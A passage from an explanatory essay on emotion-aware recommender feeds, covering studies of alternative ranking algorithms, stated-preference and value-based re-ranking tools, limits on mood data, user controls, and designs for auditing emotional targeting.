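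A feed could also aim for a variety of emotions. The effective number of emotions, which Mazeika and colleagues used to measure how far viewers' responses to a clip differ, can also measure the variety in a list of clips. If eight clips out of ten mainly evoke anger, one amusement and one tenderness, the number is 1.9. If four evoke anger, three amusement and three tenderness, it is 3.0. Variety depends on the whole list, so the software would have to add it after scoring the clips, by replacing some that evoke anger with others that scored slightly lower.

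Research finds that more varied recommendations usually increase satisfaction and engagement up to a point, but most of it concerns the variety of items rather than feelings. A feed split almost evenly between disgust, dread and fury would also score 3.0. A limit on extremes may do more to help someone who is shown only diet videos. Stray and colleagues cite a method that trains a recommender to reduce the share of potentially unhealthy content seen by the users who get the most of it. In tests, the method improved both the worst cases and the average.

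### Six months of different rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to directly compare how several alternative rankings, each running on several platforms, affect outcomes such as political hostility and wellbeing. The team held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of its own. A browser extension applied the five algorithms to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants included a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings.

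One algorithm moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. A second did the same but also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third added reliable news, a fourth replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties, and a fifth replaced them with ones that contradicted party stereotypes.

Together, the five algorithms reduced hostility between partisans by 0.027 standard deviations. People spent 19 more seconds a day on X, but 22 fewer on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit. The algorithms had no detectable effect on wellbeing, but people's ratings of their experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations. The algorithms that added news and challenged stereotypes accounted for most of that fall. The algorithm that demoted outrage reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening people's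 experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five.

These results are disappointing for anyone who hoped that a kinder feed would make people happier. Piccardi and colleagues had found less anger while people scrolled, but feeling calmer for a quarter of an hour may not make someone's life better. The extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a platform that changed its own ranking might have a larger effect. It would also change what creators have a reason to post.

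### Who decides which feelings are good

Predicted pleasantness is also a proxy, and software that maximises a proxy tends to raise it in ways nobody wanted. A feed optimised for pleasantness might fill up with puppy videos, and one optimised for "worth your time" with documentaries that people feel they ought to like.

Companies can reduce this problem by using the prediction to set a limit instead of a goal. Stray and colleagues describe how product teams set "guardrails", which limit how much a change may worsen some measure. A team could reject any new formula that raised predicted distress by more than 2 per cent, however much it increased viewing time. The feed could still show sad clips, and the software would be less likely to exploit the predictor's mistakes. Companies could combine such a limit with a penalty on preference shifts.

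Sad and infuriating posts can be worth seeing, as in the earlier example of a friend whose father has died. Stray and colleagues suggest identifying posts by people who could use support, for example after a bereavement. The software that recognises sadness could then move the friend's post up. This answers the objection well, but only if the designers want friends to support each other and not just to feel cheerful.

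Even with more accurate predictions of users' feelings, someone still has to decide whether a platform should refuse to show diet videos to a user who asks for them but probably has an eating disorder. Stray and colleagues mention panels of users as one way to make such decisions, and describe a food-donation service where donors, drivers and food banks helped write the ranking formula. Kazienko and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Responsible Recommender Systems*, argue that users should consciously decide how much they want a recommender to stir their emotions, partly because providers may be tempted to exploit them.

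Even ranking by engagement promotes some feelings over others. It seems reasonable to let adults choose which feelings to promote and have the company set limits only where serious harm is likely. However, most people never change their settings, so whoever sets the default decides for most users.

### Asking people what they want to feel

If people can tell a recommender what they want, it doesn't have to infer their mood. Hasan and Bunescu (2025), in *Leveraging Descriptions of Emotional Preferences in Recommender Systems*, designed a system in which a reader describes the book she is looking for, including how it should make her feel. She can write the description herself or pick emotions from a wheel and then choose more specific statements. The model combines her request with her past reading, ratings and reviews to score every book.

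Hasan and Bunescu had no collection of real requests, so they tested the model on requests that GPT-4o wrote from readers' reviews, worded as if the reader hadn't opened the book yet. For each request, the model had to find the reviewed book among about 143,000. It put the right book in its top ten 15.6 per cent of the time when the request described both feelings and content, but only 2.9 per cent of the time when it described feelings alone. The second figure is lower partly because many books could satisfy a wish for something "so much fun to read".

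Stated feelings contain useful information. Another recommender, which had to pick the right book out of 20, succeeded 19.4 per cent of the time without them and 37.6 per cent with them. But the test was easier than real use, because each request came from someone who had already read the book. It also didn't measure whether the recommended books made anyone feel the way they had asked to feel.

Saying which feelings they want takes effort for users, and they may find it hard to do in advance. Asking them also doesn't guarantee privacy. A request for "something gentle after the funeral" reveals more than four finished sad clips, so the company should delete the request once it has made the recommendation. The same applies to systems such as *Bonsai* (2025), which lets people describe the social media feed they want in their own words.

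### Ranking by stated values

Browser extensions can re-rank a feed without the platform's help. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) offers users of X a library of 78 values, such as wisdom, humour and compassion, which they can turn up or down. The extension collects about 70 posts from the For You feed. A language model rates each post 0, 1 or 2 on every value the user has chosen, and the software adds up the ratings using the user's weights.

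Suppose a user gives compassion a weight of 1 and cheerfulness 0.5. A friend's post about her father's death might rate 2 for compassion and 0 for cheerfulness, for a score of 2. A kitten video that rates 0 for compassion and 2 for cheerfulness would score 1, so the sad post would come first. But people do care about emotional tone. In an experiment, the 44 people who tried the full library gave "Cheerful" a higher average weight than "Wisdom" or "Honest".

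Re-ranking adds a delay of five to ten seconds and works only on computers. It sends the posts to an outside company's model, and it can only reorder posts that X has already put in the feed. The model's judgement of whether a post expressed a value matched people's 81 per cent of the time.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tested whether people could tell which of two unlabelled versions of their own feed reflected a value they held strongly. They were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a second experiment, people used sliders to set the weights themselves. They recognised the resulting feed 73 per cent of the time if they had changed one slider, but only 62 per cent if they had changed more. A control panel with 19 sliders may therefore give people more control over their feed than they can notice in the results.

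Neither study followed people for long enough to show whether they were better off. In Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, Ziv Epstein warns that such tools are not a cure-all and could produce feeds that merely echo people's tastes. Both tools also score one post at a time, so someone who asks for compassion could get twenty posts about bereavement in a row. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, by contrast, judged a feed as a whole, weighing its balance of perspectives.

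### Limits on data

A company could keep its emotion tags in a system that has no access to viewing histories. This would prevent the calculation that inferred an 80 per cent chance of low mood from a user finishing four sad clips. The company could still use the tags for rules that apply to everyone, such as showing no more than two distressing clips in a row, because the software would need to know only the order of the clips. However, the app couldn't offer soothing clips to the people who need them most.

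The separation costs the company little and is fairly easy to inspect, but it offers only partial protection because a recommender that learns from behaviour can pick up mood without any tags, as the example of the user vectors showed. To limit this, the company would also have to restrict how quickly those vectors change, which would make its recommendations slower to follow a new interest.

Another option is to estimate mood on the phone and delete the estimate when the app closes. The server would send a few hundred candidate clips with their tags, and the phone would rank them. Kolluri and colleagues also suggest running their language model locally, to avoid sending people's posts to outside servers. Local processing uses battery and storage, and usually requires a smaller, less accurate model.

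Even if a user's mood is inferred only on her phone, the phone's reports to the company can reveal it. Suppose 20 per cent of users are in a low mood, and the software picks a soothing playlist for 90 per cent of them and for 20 per cent of everyone else. If the company learns that a phone played the soothing playlist, the chance that its owner is in a low mood rises from 20 to 53 per cent. The phone could delay its reports or add random errors to them, but the company would then learn less about which recommendations worked. Even when local processing protects the user's privacy, it doesn't prevent manipulation, because a phone can run a manipulative ranking just as well as a server can.

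A ban on using emotional state to choose advertisements or time notifications would protect the user's interests more directly. Stray and colleagues point out that platforms often use separate systems to choose posts and advertisements, so an app could use someone's mood to pick a song without sharing that mood with advertisers. The company would lose any revenue it earned by targeting people when they were vulnerable. A blanket ban would also stop it from withholding a gambling advertisement because someone seemed desperate, so the rule would need an exception for withholding advertisements or notifications.

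The ban has to cover data that can stand in for mood, as well as any variable called "mood". If a user opens 10 per cent of her notifications on ordinary evenings and 20 per cent when she feels low, a scheduler that learns from her recent responses may send more of them on bad evenings without ever estimating how she feels. To prevent this, the company could let the scheduler use only the hours she has chosen and her long-term habits. The case for these data limits rests mostly on this kind of reasoning, because the experiments on alternative feeds changed what people saw without restricting what the company was allowed to know.

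### Controls that people can see and reset

A mood control could show the user the app's estimate of her mood and let her correct it or turn the feature off. Some people, though, won't want to open a music app and read that they seem depressed, especially if the estimate is wrong. A reset has to delete the learned vector as well as any labels, and stop the software from rebuilding the vector from old logs. A full reset would throw away years of useful information about a user's taste, so many people would probably prefer a button that deletes only one evening's data.

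The evidence on user controls is discouraging. Most people don't use them, and many don't know they exist. Stray and colleagues cite a study in which people were more satisfied with a system when they had controls, even though the controls had random effects. In another, people who could adjust the diversity of their feed couldn't tell how diverse it was. One of the people Kolluri and colleagues interviewed complained that the effect of marking posts "not interested" didn't last, because one mistake brought the same topic back.

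To test whether a control works, a company could reset the accounts of half of a group of volunteers and measure how quickly their old feeds return. Reporting that users like the control doesn't show that it works. Since most people will never find the setting, a recommender should use inferred mood only if the user turns it on.

### How an outsider could detect emotional targeting

Jamie and colleagues' audit of TikTok used accounts that lingered on mental-health videos. This method can't separate mood from taste, because a contented person might linger on the same videos. To test for emotional targeting, an auditor needs accounts that interact with the content identically and differ only in some other sign of mood.

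Here is one possible design for an app that has both a feed and an AI assistant:

1. The auditor sets up 100 pairs of adult accounts, matched on age, city and type of phone. For a week, a script opens every account at the same times and finishes every third clip, whatever it is. This shows how much the accounts in a pair differ by chance.
2. In the second week, the script tosses a coin for each pair. Every evening, one account tells the assistant it has had a miserable day, and the other sends a message of the same length about an ordinary day. Both go on watching every third clip.
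3. The auditor compares things chosen in advance, such as the share of advertisements for beauty products, gambling and loans, the timing of notifications and the number of sad clips.

Suppose each account sees 200 advertisements in the second week, and 10 per cent are normally in the chosen categories. If the advertisements were independent of one another, the average difference between the accounts in a pair would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, and a rise from 10 to 11 per cent would be clear. Real advertisements come in campaigns, so they are not independent, and the auditor would probably need more pairs. Other pairs could each test a single signal, such as slow scrolling or a sad face in front of the camera.

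A difference would show that the message affected what the account received, but not that the software had labelled anyone sad. Finding no difference would rule out little, because the accounts are new, while a platform can compare a real user's evening with years of her ordinary behaviour. The platform might also recognise the scripts and treat them differently, and adult accounts would miss any targeting of fifteen-year-olds. As Stray and colleagues point out, automated accounts can reveal what a system recommends but not whether it persuades anyone.

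Data donated by real people would fill some of these gaps. The browser extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge recorded 196 million items that participants saw and 84 million of their actions. It also put one of five survey questions into their feeds each week, which gives about five answers to each question per person in six months. An auditor studying mood would need to ask about it at least daily, and could then check whether the same person saw different advertisements on days when they reported a low mood.

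If she did, her own behaviour could be the reason, since she may search for different things when she is low. Volunteers also aren't typical users. About 17,000 people installed that extension, but only 3,739 answered the last survey. Donated feeds also contain other people's posts, including those of friends who never agreed to take part.

Only the company's own records can show what it tried and what it knew. Platforms test most changes on random groups of users, so an auditor with access to those records could look for experiments on notification timing, see which results the team cared about and check what the team did when a version increased both viewing time and complaints. The auditor could also ask for a new experiment in which the advertising system uses only users' long-term averages, not their last hour of behaviour. If sales fell, some of them had depended on something temporary.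 Mood reports from volunteers in both groups could show whether the fall was largest on their bad days.

This audit would be the most informative of the three but the hardest to carry out, because the auditor would need either the company's cooperation or the legal power to demand its logs. The company would also know exactly what the auditor was looking for, and employees who expect an outsider to read their notes may stop writing down why they launched a change.
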